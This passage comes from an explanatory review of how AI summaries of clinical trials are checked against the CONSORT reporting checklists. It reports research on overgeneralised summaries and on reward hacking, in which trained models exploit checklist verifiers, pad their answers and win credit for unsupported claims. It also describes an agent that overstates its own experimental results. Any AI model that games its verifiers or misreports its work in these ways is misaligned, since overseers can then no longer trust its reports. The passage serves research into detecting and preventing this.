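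*This Treatment Works, Right?* (Yun, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) examines bias in the user's question instead of the source. Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered pairs of questions such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" from the same trial abstracts. Another model judged which way each answer said the evidence pointed. The two answers agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the models answered the positive question twice. Agreement was lower with opposite wording for every model.

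Answers to an identical question disagreed almost a quarter of the time, and the effect of wording is small by comparison. Some of that disagreement may come from the judge's inconsistency. But a test that runs each abstract only once could easily mistake random variation for the effect of a rule.

Wording mattered more in longer conversations, where the user mentioned a friend's good experience and online testimonials, then asked for confirmation that the treatment was safe. Hopeful patients will put this kind of pressure on a summariser, which will also face spin from authors, so a developer should test the four steps in conversations like these as well as with neutral requests.

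## What the checklists leave out

*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) quotes a summary by Meta's Llama 3.3 of a trial of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for controlling blood sugar in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was only that two particular doses had controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks, without affecting body mass index.

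A summary containing that sentence could still meet all 15 presence criteria in CONSORT for Abstracts. Only the conclusions item could catch the problem, and its short wording doesn't mention how broad a conclusion may be. This is one of several faults in model-written text that CONSORT covers only partly or not at all:

| Fault | Nearest CONSORT requirement | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| A claim broader than the source | "Generalisability", within the item on limitations; "avoiding over-generalisation", in the explanation of the abstract checklist | Vague |
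| A claim that the source doesn't contain | The introduction to the abstract checklist rules out information missing from the paper | No item |
| More confidence than the full paper justifies | An interpretation consistent with the results | Vague |
| Treating several papers on one trial as several trials | The registration number, which identifies the trial | Indirect |
| Overstating the results of an agent's own experiments | Items on planned outcomes and unplanned analyses | For trials only |

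In CONSORT 2025, Hopewell and colleagues deleted the separate item on generalisability and moved the subject to the item on limitations. A model can meet that item by naming patients the trial may not represent, and still write "dulaglutide is effective" in the next line without limiting the claim to the patients studied.

### Claims broader than the source

Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, 4,300 of them of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. They counted a text as generalised if it stated at least one result in any of these forms:

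- a generic, which is a present-tense statement about a whole category without a word like "some" or "many" ("parental warmth is protective")
- any other claim in the present tense, which extends a finding beyond the people studied
- a recommendation, such as that doctors should consider a particular diet

Of 100 abstracts from leading medical journals, 20 were generalised in this sense. The newer models' summaries of the same abstracts were generalised more often:

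| Model | Simple request | Request to work step by step | Request for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | Not tested | Not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Subtracting the original 20 gives the headline figure, which is that the worst three models overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases.

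Telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies roughly doubled the overall odds of a generalised summary compared with the simple request (odds ratio 1.90, 95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the instruction may have backfired, as telling people not to think of a pink elephant does, but they didn't test that explanation. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, however, the figure fell from 31 to 24. Still, a developer can't rely on a rule that only demands accuracy, which is a point in favour of itemised specifications.

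Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, had a larger effect than the wording of the request. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0 than at 0.7.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with people, using expert summaries of 100 medical articles from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a service for doctors. The models' odds of producing a generalised summary were 4.85 times the experts' (3.06 to 7.70). This figure covers only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek. The abstract's phrase "nearly five times more likely" is too strong, because the figure compares odds rather than probabilities. If 30% of the experts' summaries were generalised, for example, the models' share would be about 68%, a little over twice as high.

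Peters and Chin-Yee suggest Claude for summarising research, and none of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts. But the study doesn't show that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was free of overgeneralisation. It generalised 40 summaries, and ChatGPT-4.5 generalised 41. The paper counts the ChatGPT-4.5 result as significant (p = 0.047) and the Claude 3.7 result as not significant (p = 0.064), but neither meets its corrected threshold of 0.025. The odds ratio for Claude 3.7 was 2.3, with an interval from about 0.95 to 5.5.

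### Error or style?

A statement that is broader than its source isn't always wrong. Peters and Chin-Yee compared statements with their sources and did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader ones.

The paper's main measure also depends heavily on tense. Generics are in the present tense by definition and recommendations nearly always are, so almost any text that states a result in the present tense counts as generalised. In the paper's breakdown for the four older models, the number of newly generalised summaries equals the number that switched from past to present tense in all eight combinations of model and request.

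Some of these switches hardly matter. One abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats than avoiding caffeine, and ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that it "does not significantly increase" them. Others are errors. One abstract concluded that a procedure for patients with severely reduced blood flow to the leg was safe and that doctors could perform it successfully. DeepSeek called it "a safe and effective treatment option", but performing the procedure successfully doesn't prove that it helps.

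Differences between journals are further evidence that the measure partly captures style. Of the original abstracts, 88 of the 100 from *Nature*, *Science* and two other journals were generalised by this measure, compared with 20 of the 100 from medical journals. It is more likely that medical journals prefer the past tense and the others don't than that most of the other journals' abstracts overgeneralise.

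Recommendations are closer to a measure of error, and the older models did fairly well on them. They added a recommendation to at most 5% of summaries and, overall, removed more recommendations than they added.

The coders agreed well with an independent third coder (kappa between 0.79 and 0.95). They agreed far better than the raters of unsupported recommendations in robotics trials did, probably because tense is easy to see. But coders who judge tense reliably can still miss errors. "The drug helped heart patients" is in the past tense but would be too broad if the trial had enrolled only men over 70.

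Tense matters partly because it can change how widely readers think a finding applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) had 192 laypeople and 240 people with graduate degrees rate one-sentence research conclusions on five-point scales, and collected 100 responses from ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Ratings of how widely a finding applied were 0.36 points lower for past-tense versions than for generics. Past-tense claims were also rated slightly more credible, which should reassure developers who worry that careful wording sounds weak.

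When a generic claim was changed to the past tense, psychologists lowered their ratings by about half a point more than laypeople did. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest enforcing the past tense, but this might help laypeople least, even though they are the readers who most need help.

The same study tested a newer model, ChatGPT-5. Given four ways of reporting a finding, it chose the bare generic ("XYZ is an effective treatment") 52% of the time. Only 6% of people chose it, while 64% preferred "this study suggests". Choosing between four phrases is very different from writing a summary, though, and nobody seems to have repeated the original experiment with models released in 2026.

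*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) reports more encouraging results from a related test. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave 75 answers about papers on microbes and cancer, with no invented or distorted information, though their true error rates could still be as high as about 4%. The smaller GPT-5 Nano made seven such errors and Gemini 2.5 Flash made two. But Gemini 2.5 Pro left out the most information, and leaving out a dose or time limit is what made the dulaglutide summary too broad.

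### Claims that are not in the source

Unsupported claims were the main failure in Williams's benchmark of 1,800 trial summaries, but that finding is based on only 51 summaries, which one person scored by hand. The scale ran from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The average for unsupported claims was 1.55, so at least 23 of the 51 summaries scored 1. The next lowest average was 2.29, for factual accuracy.

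The models had clear instructions, too. Every prompt told them to use only the trial record and to acknowledge missing data instead of filling it in.

An unsupported claim can still be true. Williams gives the example of a sentence about how a drug works that isn't in the trial record. It could be correct and even useful to a patient, but the reader would wrongly assume that the trial had shown it. Whether researchers count such sentences as errors affects their results. This may partly explain the wide range of published hallucination rates for medical summaries, which *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM* gives as 1.47% to 61.6%. That paper is itself a reporting checklist, but it covers studies of medical summarisation, not the summaries.

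CONSORT is poorly suited to finding claims that a summary adds to its source. A checker looks for each checklist item in the summary, so a sentence that matches no item goes unchecked. To find unsupported claims, the checker has to take each sentence in the summary and look for its basis in the source.

Williams tried to automate the scoring of unsupported claims with a small language model that estimated whether the trial record supported each sentence. Its scores had practically no correlation with the human scores (−0.06), so their small improvement when Williams connected the tested models to a medical database doesn't show that those models made fewer unsupported claims.

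### Summaries based on abstracts

A summary can also match its source perfectly and still mislead, as when a model repeats an abstract's spin. Some services give the model only the abstract. *Trial Files*, for example, describes a service that has summarised important trials for clinicians since 2023 by sending each abstract to one of OpenAI's models.

Abstracts may sound more confident than the papers they come from. In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) had one of OpenAI's open models read articles from eight journals and rate, from 1 to 10, how strongly each section stated the main result. In six of the journals, the discussion had the lowest average rating, below both the abstract and the conclusions.

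A model that reads only a paper's abstract probably starts from a firmer version of the claim than the full text gives. But Thelwall's model read the whole article each time and wrote no summaries. A direct test would compare the wording of two summaries of each paper by that model, one written from the abstract and one from the full text.

Missing information is easier to demonstrate. Guo and colleagues scored 182 children's dentistry abstracts, of which ten clearly defined the primary outcome and four named the funder. *Assessment of the Quality of Reporting of Randomised Controlled Trials* found that abstracts in general medical journals reported 70% of the CONSORT items on average, against 32% in ear, nose and throat journals, though the samples were only 15 and 18 abstracts.

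The dental abstracts met fewer than five of the 16 items on average, so a summary of a typical one would need about 11 statements that the source doesn't report something. Few people would want to read that, so it would be better to give the model the full paper.

Mayo-Wilson (2025), in *Complete reporting of clinical trials requires more than journal articles*, argues that a few thousand words may be too few for a complete trial report, and that protocols, analysis plans, code and, where possible, data should be available alongside the article. The original CONSORT checklist fitted on half a page, while the detailed 2025 version runs to 12 pages. CONSORT also has 32 extensions for particular kinds of trial, outcome or article section, and users typically have to consult four or five documents.

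Requiring a model to be faithful to an article can't make it report a side effect that the article omits. The model can report the side effect if it reads the trial's registry entry and finds it listed there. Mayo-Wilson wants objective criteria for judging whether a report meets each checklist item, partly because they would help AI tools assess manuscripts. For items such as the trial's setting, it isn't clear what counts as a complete description.

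### Several papers on one trial

CONSORT covers one trial at a time, but an assistant that answers a medical question usually has to combine several papers. Researchers often publish more than one paper on a trial, and a model that treats each paper as a separate trial will overstate the evidence even if it summarises every one correctly.

Suppose the heart-drug researchers publish four papers that all report the same difference in hospital admissions. The drug group's risk is 2 percentage points lower, with a confidence interval from about 6 points lower to 2 points higher. A model that pooled the papers as if they were four separate trials would divide the standard error by $\sqrt{4}$, halving the width of the interval. The interval would then run from 3.9 to 0.1 points lower, and the result would look statistically significant even though the extra papers add no patients.

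Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models make this kind of mistake. One case starts from the main report of STRIVE, a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. They asked GPT-5.5 which of two other papers came from an independent trial, and in all ten attempts it correctly chose the report of the ARISE trial over a later analysis of STRIVE.

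In separate requests, the researchers added one of the papers and asked GPT-5.5 to judge the combined evidence. When they added the later STRIVE analysis, the model marked it as independent support in all five attempts. It did the same in two other cases, although it handled exact repeats of a passage correctly. GPT-5.5 had the relevant ability but didn't apply it, like the models that could detect spin but still rated the treatments too highly.

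An instruction to combine evidence by trial helped some models. In two further cases, GPT-5.5 made the mistake in four of five attempts without the instruction. With it, GPT-5.5 never made the mistake and still counted the truly independent trial. The small models Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B made the mistake every time, even with the instruction. The researchers picked these few cases, so the results don't show how common the problem is. The models also only marked papers as independent and did not pool any numbers.

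CONSORT for Abstracts includes a partial solution, the trial registration number. Hopewell and colleagues included it partly because it links papers on the same trial and so reduces double counting in systematic reviews. The number helps only if authors report it, which fewer than 4% of the dental abstracts did, and if the model then uses it to group the papers. Krishna and colleagues note that Cochrane's handbook already instructs reviewers to link multiple reports of one study.

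### Other readers and other fields

The abstract checklist reflects what professionals want to know. In the survey that helped select its items, 40% of respondents were methodologists, 22% were health-care professionals and 13% were journal editors, and the published breakdown has no category for patients.

A patient deciding whether to take the heart drug doesn't need the registration number or the method of allocation. Krishna and colleagues describe FactPICO, a test of plain-language summaries, which covers only the participants, the treatment, what the researchers compared it with, the outcomes and the findings. Those are sensible basics for lay readers, but the list should also include harms. Williams defined faithfulness differently for each audience, emphasising dosing and patient selection for doctors, the balance of risks and benefits for patients, and comparative effectiveness for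 insurers.

A specification could therefore have one list per audience, but a shorter list for lay readers should still require the details that limit a finding's scope. Omitting the allocation method from a patient's summary does no harm, but omitting "over 26 weeks" might, and laypeople already tend to read findings more broadly than psychologists and biomedical researchers do.

Outside health research, many fields have no comparable checklist, and CONSORT's items don't always transfer. For example, a historian has no primary outcome to report. Papers are also structured differently. In a humanities journal, Thelwall's model could rate all three of an abstract, a discussion and a conclusion in only 193 of 1,217 articles. Rules against broadening a source's claims, making unsupported claims and double counting transfer much better, because they concern the relationship between a summary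 and its sources.

### Agents that report their own experiments

Some AI agents now run experiments and write up the results themselves. Suppose a developer asks one to invent a method for training models that works as well as a recent method designed by humans. After many experiments, the agent's best method achieves 5% of the human-designed method's gain, but the agent describes this in its report as a promising advance.

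A rule about faithfulness to a published source doesn't help when an agent reports its own experiments, because there is no such source. The agent is in the same position as researchers reporting a trial, for whom CONSORT was designed, and several items have obvious equivalents. The primary outcome becomes a measure of success chosen before the experiments begin. The flow diagram, which accounts for every participant, becomes a count of every run, including the failures.

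The number of attempts matters even more than in medicine because an agent can make so many. If it tries 50 useless variations and runs an independent test on each at the usual 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is $1-0.95^{50}$, or 92%. A report that describes only the best variation would be misleading even if every number in it were correct.

An agent's report should also be easier to check than an author's. A developer can log every run and compare the report with the log, as long as the agent can't edit it, whereas a journal editor rarely sees what happened in the clinic. But the agent in this example could disclose all its runs and still describe 5% of the human gain as a promising advance.

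### What new items could add

Most of these faults could have a criterion of their own, and part of each criterion would be easy to check:

| Possible criterion | What a program could check | What would still need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| The main conclusion keeps the source's participants, treatment, comparison and time span | Whether each appears | Whether a missing limit matters to this reader |
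| Every claim cites a passage in the source, and background knowledge is labelled | Whether the passage exists | Whether it supports the claim |
| The summary states whether the model read the abstract, the full paper or the registry entry | The record of what the model opened | Whether the unread parts would change the conclusion |
| An answer based on several papers gives the number of separate trials | Registration numbers | Whether papers without a number share participants |
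| An agent's report gives the number of runs and the measure of success chosen beforehand | The log | Whether the comparison with other methods was fair |

The criteria on what the model read and how many trials it found would come closest to filling a gap in the checklists, since a program could decide most cases. The first two criteria would narrow the search for errors but leave the hardest decision to a person or a capable model. For dulaglutide, a program could report that the summary had dropped the doses and the 26 weeks, but that person or model would still have to decide whether a patient needs to know the doses and whether the full paper justifies calling the drug safe.

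The table has no criterion for confidence, because it is hard to say how confidently anyone should state the findings of a single trial. Gumus's rubric could prescribe the wording because Cochrane's reviewers had already graded the evidence. For a new trial that nobody has graded, the model has to grade the evidence itself before it can choose the wording.

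## What happens when a model is trained to satisfy a checklist

A verifier that is right 83% of the time gives a somewhat inaccurate compliance figure in an audit, but when it is used in training, it rewards some bad answers and the model learns to write more of them. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score without improving what it was meant to measure.

A model trained on a CONSORT rubric could exploit errors in the verifier, for example by writing that a result was "precisely estimated" and getting credit for a confidence interval it never gave. It could also meet the rubric's items while writing a worse summary, like the padded breast cancer abstract, which scored 93% despite its misleading conclusion. A better verifier would detect the missing interval but would still give the padded abstract 93%.

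A model can fool a checklist verifier without being trained to. In 2024 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS offered authors an assistant, built on GPT-4, that checked their answers to its 15-question checklist. Authors made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up test in which another model rewrote the authors' justifications while the papers stayed the same. Scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions, and the assistant accepted some fabricated justifications, such as a description of hardware that appeared nowhere in the paper. NeurIPS (2024) concluded that the assistant could help authors but might be a poor substitute for human review.

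### Fooling the verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how this problem develops during training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science questions. Each question had its own rubric from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics. The model wrote 16 answers to each question without seeing the rubric, and a verifier marked them.

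The team did this once with a weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but did not affect the training. On the untrained model's medical answers, the weak verifier agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and the strong one on 92%. The better checkers in the tests on published trials were about as accurate as the weak verifier, so a developer might well choose a verifier of similar accuracy.

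Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited and calculated what it calls the exploitation rate:

$$\text{exploitation rate}=\frac{\sum_k w_k N_k J_k}{\sum_k w_k N_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, $N_k$ is 1 if the verifier credits the criterion now but did not 25 steps earlier, and $J_k$ is 1 if all three judges reject it. If the verifier newly credits 100 equally weighted criteria and all three judges reject 65 of them, the rate is 65%. A criterion that even one judge accepts doesn't count as exploited, so the measure is conservative.

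With the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. For models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, trained on the medical questions with the weak verifier, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points. Larger models got better scores from the panel, but they exploited the verifier's mistakes just as much.

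The verifier's random mistakes could explain part of the rise. Once a model stops improving, it earns fewer new credits fairly, so these mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits even if the model hasn't become any better at causing them. But random mistakes wouldn't make the answers worse, and there is some evidence that the answers did get worse. On HealthBench, which uses physicians' criteria, the model trained with the weak verifier improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then fell to 27.7%, while the score the verifier gave it kept rising. Mahmoud's team puts the loss at a quarter of the earlier gain, but the published scores imply a fifth. The model trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

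The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and science experts, the strong verifier matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, with a macro F1 of about 0.80 in each case. So some of the 15% to 21% of credits that the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak verifier did worse, at 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science.

### Three kinds of mistaken credit

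Across all four runs, the panel rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. Mahmoud's team had a model describe why the verifier had gone wrong in each case and sorted the descriptions into three groups of similar size. The examples below show what each kind of error might look like in a summary of the heart-drug trial:

| Verifier's error | Share of cases | Criterion | Text that wrongly gets credit |
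|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound requirement | 36% | Gives both admission rates and the confidence interval | "10% of patients on the drug and 12% on placebo went into hospital" |
| Treats something implied as if the text stated it | 35% | States that hospital admission was the primary outcome | "Researchers studied whether the drug keeps patients out of hospital" |
| Accepts something related but different | 29% | Gives the absolute difference in admissions | "Admissions were 17% lower on the drug" |

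The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. A developer can therefore expect these mistakes from any verifier, which is another reason to split compound items and name the exact figures in the criteria.

Clear instructions to the verifier weren't enough. It had to explain each decision and fail a criterion if any part was missing, but with lists of examples, an answer didn't need to include everything after "such as" or "including". If a developer used the same instructions with the criterion "reports the primary result, including its confidence interval", summaries without an interval could pass.

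### Higher scores for worse answers

Even with the strong verifier, training produced answers that scored better on the rubric but that judges liked less. Mahmoud's team showed the three judges answers to 500 medical questions from the original model and the trained one. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they compared the answers without it.

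They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Answers that met more presence criteria also tended to contain more false claims, but the share of claims that were false was no higher. The trained model seems to have produced more false claims mainly because its longer answers contained more claims.

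The judges without a rubric still had instructions to count false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter answer that was fully accurate. This standard is sensible for medical advice, but it worked against long answers, and a judge with different instructions might have preferred the original model less often. No physicians compared the two sets of answers.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics' contents explain the result. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, and the share that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%. Absence criteria carried 8.6%, and the share met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Some of the gains were very easy to make. The largest gain of any type was for safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, where the share met rose from 26% to 60%.

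This explanation is plausible but untested, because the team never trained a model on a more balanced rubric. The team repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions, whose rubrics give absence criteria 22.5% of the weight, and found that overall quality fell much less (0.24 points instead of 1.02). But this was the same model, trained on RubricHub rubrics, and the judges rated its answers without a rubric. The smaller fall must therefore come from the questions, so it can't show that more absence criteria in training would help.

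### Would CONSORT cause the same problem?

If all items are weighted equally, CONSORT for Abstracts favours presence criteria even more than the RubricHub rubrics do. Fifteen of its 16 journal items are presence criteria, so they carry 94% of the weight and the conclusion carries 6%. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train on CONSORT, and there are reasons to expect both better and worse results from doing so.

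A model has less to gain from padding a trial summary. The RubricHub medical rubrics have about 30 criteria each, and the trained model met well under half of them by weight, so another paragraph could always raise its score. A summary can cover all of CONSORT for Abstracts in 250 to 300 words, and adding more words after that doesn't raise the score. The facts a summary needs are also in the trial paper, so a program can check many of them, whereas Mahmoud's model answered from memory.

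The greater worry is that, if the result carries over, training on CONSORT would produce summaries that name the funder, describe the blinding and give the registration number, but whose conclusions are no more honest than before. A model that has learned from published abstracts to write "at least as effective" would lose one point in 16 for it, and could offset that loss by stating the trial's status.

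A developer can check for this weakness before training. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item, without saying anything useful about it, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as it moved when they reworded an answer without changing its meaning.

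### Criteria that must hold together

The same paper blames adding up the criteria more than the criteria themselves. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on RubricHub's medical questions and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on separate, physician-agreed criteria for whether the answer gets the main decision right for that user.

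Ordinary training on the sum of the criteria raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered a prompt that said only "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in verbose text.

The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each question into two to five groups. A group earns its points only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, which names something that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains, such as delaying urgent care. If the criteria are independent, the expected gain from making criterion $i$ more likely is proportional to

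$$W\prod_{j\neq i}p_j$$

where $W$ is the weight of the group and $p_j$ is the chance that the answer meets each of the other criteria in it. For the heart-drug trial, one group might contain the primary outcome, its result and a conclusion that agrees with the result. If the model never writes an honest conclusion, one of the $p_j$ is zero, and adding the confidence interval earns nothing.

The researchers compared this with several simpler changes (averages of three training runs):

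| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with critical criteria weighted three times as heavily | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Original criteria in groups, all or nothing | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 35.1 | 36.3 |
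| One overall mark from a judge that has read the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so adding them up was part of the problem. Mahmoud's explanation, that rubrics fail to penalise many faults, could account for some of the rest.

Partial credit and a single overall mark both worked about as well as all-or-nothing scoring, so the scoring doesn't need to be strict to get the benefit. The benefit seems to come from letting no criterion earn points entirely on its own.

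Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help. This fits the breast cancer example, where tripling the conclusion's weight wouldn't have been enough.

Even with ProRubric, the trained model's answers were less appropriate than the untrained model's and about three times as long. In comparisons without a rubric, one judge preferred ProRubric's medical answers to the untrained model's in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide, while another preferred the untrained model's in 80%. The results also differ by field. Ordinary training on summed criteria made answers less appropriate in medicine and, to a lesser extent, in science and dialogue, but it improved creative and other writing. A trial summary is a piece of writing about medicine, so it isn't clear which result would apply.

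Grouping has a further weakness for CONSORT, because the group scores are still added together. If the primary outcome, its result and the conclusion form one group of three items, a summary with a misleading conclusion can still score 13/16, or 81%, from the other items. Giving no reward unless the conclusion is honest closes this gap, but it can leave the model with little to learn from. When the researchers merged all the criteria into one group, about two thirds of the sets of answers to the same question had identical rewards within the set, so the model learned nothing from them. Coverage fell slightly, to 33.5, although appropriateness held up at 36.9.

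### Leaving out criteria at random

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, start from the idea that a fixed list is easy to exploit because the same trick works at every training step. At each step, they remove a newly chosen random part of each rubric before scoring. They score all the answers to a question with the same shortened rubric, so the scores remain comparable.

They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 mark answers to separate test questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter model's score from Claude on hard HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The averages below cover steps 400 to 600, well after the peak:

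| Share of criteria omitted | Score from Claude |
|---|---|
| None | 28.2% |
| 20% | 28.7% |
| 30% | 29.2% |
| 40% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 30.1% |
| 60% | 27.7% |

The largest gain on HealthBench was 3.0 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model with half of the criteria omitted. But this was one of the few settings that the team ran twice, and the second run scored 23.1% instead of 26.2%, no better than the 23.2% without dropout. The scores in the table span only 2.4 points, less than the difference between those two runs, so they are weak evidence that omitting 50% of the criteria is better than omitting 30%, or that dropout helps on medical questions. The evidence is better for science questions, where the 8-billion-parameter model's average rose from 50.4% to 57.4%.

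Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak when dropout omitted half of the criteria, and 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stops training at the peak may gain little from dropout.

The verifier's score keeps rising, so it doesn't show when the score from a panel of judges peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper signal than the panel. They give the model the rubric, have it write answers, and measure how likely the same model would be to write those answers without the rubric. In all four of their main runs, this likelihood peaked within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score.

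Yang and colleagues also tried removing similar criteria together. If two criteria reward the same trick and each has an independent 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time, so the trick usually still earns reward. Removing them as a block raises the chance that both disappear to 50%. The block version scored better in all six comparisons, although one comparison used the weaker of the two medical runs. Against the stronger run, it would have scored the same or slightly worse.

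CONSORT for Abstracts has far fewer near-duplicates than an automatically generated rubric, so randomly omitting items may help less. It could also do harm, because if the conclusions item is omitted from half of the training steps, the model isn't penalised for a misleading conclusion in those steps. A developer should exempt that item from omission, an option the team mentions but didn't test.

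### Program checks during training

A program that compares numbers is less easily swayed by persuasive wording than a model is. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses programs to check every criterion with a definite value. One model extracts the value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it can't use it to fill in what the answer left out.

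The scoring was tested on 1,000 deliberately bad answers of four kinds. Programs reduced the rate of undeserved credit from 21.2% to 18.0% for answers designed to trick the scorer, and from 15.1% to 11.5% for answers that worked through a problem without stating a final choice. Hiding the correct values from the extracting model mattered at least as much. When the model could see them, the rates were 22.4% and 15.7% even with the programs.

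On ordinary answers, accuracy was 95.0% with the programs and 95.3% without them. A developer who tested a verifier only on ordinary summaries would see no reason to add program checks. Tests of a verifier intended for training should therefore include summaries written to fool it, such as one that discusses the precision of the estimate at length but never gives the interval.

For the heart-drug trial, the extracting model would answer "which confidence interval does the summary give for hospital admissions?" and a program would compare the answer with the paper. A model would still have to judge whether the conclusion is consistent, because Yu and colleagues don't allow a developer to turn a judgement into a value, for example by having the model extract "yes, the conclusion is consistent" and the program check for "yes".

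They also made some criteria essential, so an answer that failed any of these got no reward, however many others it met. This is much like requiring an honest conclusion. The full system raised the average score on 15 tests to between 77.7% and 78.2%, depending on the training data, compared with 76.4% to 77.4% for training on the final answer alone. The two approaches differed in several ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much the essential criteria contributed. The tests also involved interpreting images such as charts and diagrams, not summarising text.

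### Attacking the list before training

The remaining remedy changes the rubric itself. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor* (a different Yang), look for ways to exploit a rubric before a model in training can find them:

1. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious fault.
2. The verifier confirms that the answer gets full marks, and a separate judge confirms that the fault is real.
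3. Another model rewrites the rubric so that the bad answer loses marks, and a reviewer checks that the other criteria still work.
4. The process repeats for up to seven rounds, or until three rounds in a row bring no change.

In one example, a rubric about the capital of France checks only for "Paris", so an answer that puts Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent.

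The team measured a rubric's quality by how often it gave the higher score to the better of two answers. The repaired rubrics did so 77.09% of the time on average, compared with 73.97% for the best competing method and 70.11% for rubrics that a model wrote in one go. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the improvement came more from better wording than from longer lists. The rate fell to 71.69% when the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing a bad answer.

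The team also trained three small models on the repaired rubrics and compared them with models trained on other rubrics. The models trained on the repaired rubrics came first in 13 of 15 comparisons. They led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style, which suggests that their advantage didn't come just from writing more. This is only indirect evidence about reward hacking, because the team didn't track whether the training score and the quality of the answers diverged. The training questions were also general chat, and a mistake by the judge of faults could put a bad criterion into the rubric.

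Still, the method suits a reporting checklist well. Yang and colleagues must repair a new rubric for every question, which takes many model calls. CONSORT is nearly the same for every trial, so a developer could attack it once, using a few dozen trials, and have people with experience of spin check the faults this exposes. The padded breast cancer abstract would make a good first attack.

### Using the list without rewarding the score

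The training experiments also give some evidence against training on the score at all. When Mahmoud's team put each question's rubric in the untrained model's instructions, the panel judged that its answers met 75% of the medical rubrics by weight. Training with the weak verifier, in which the model never saw the rubrics, raised the figure from 25% to a peak of 38%.

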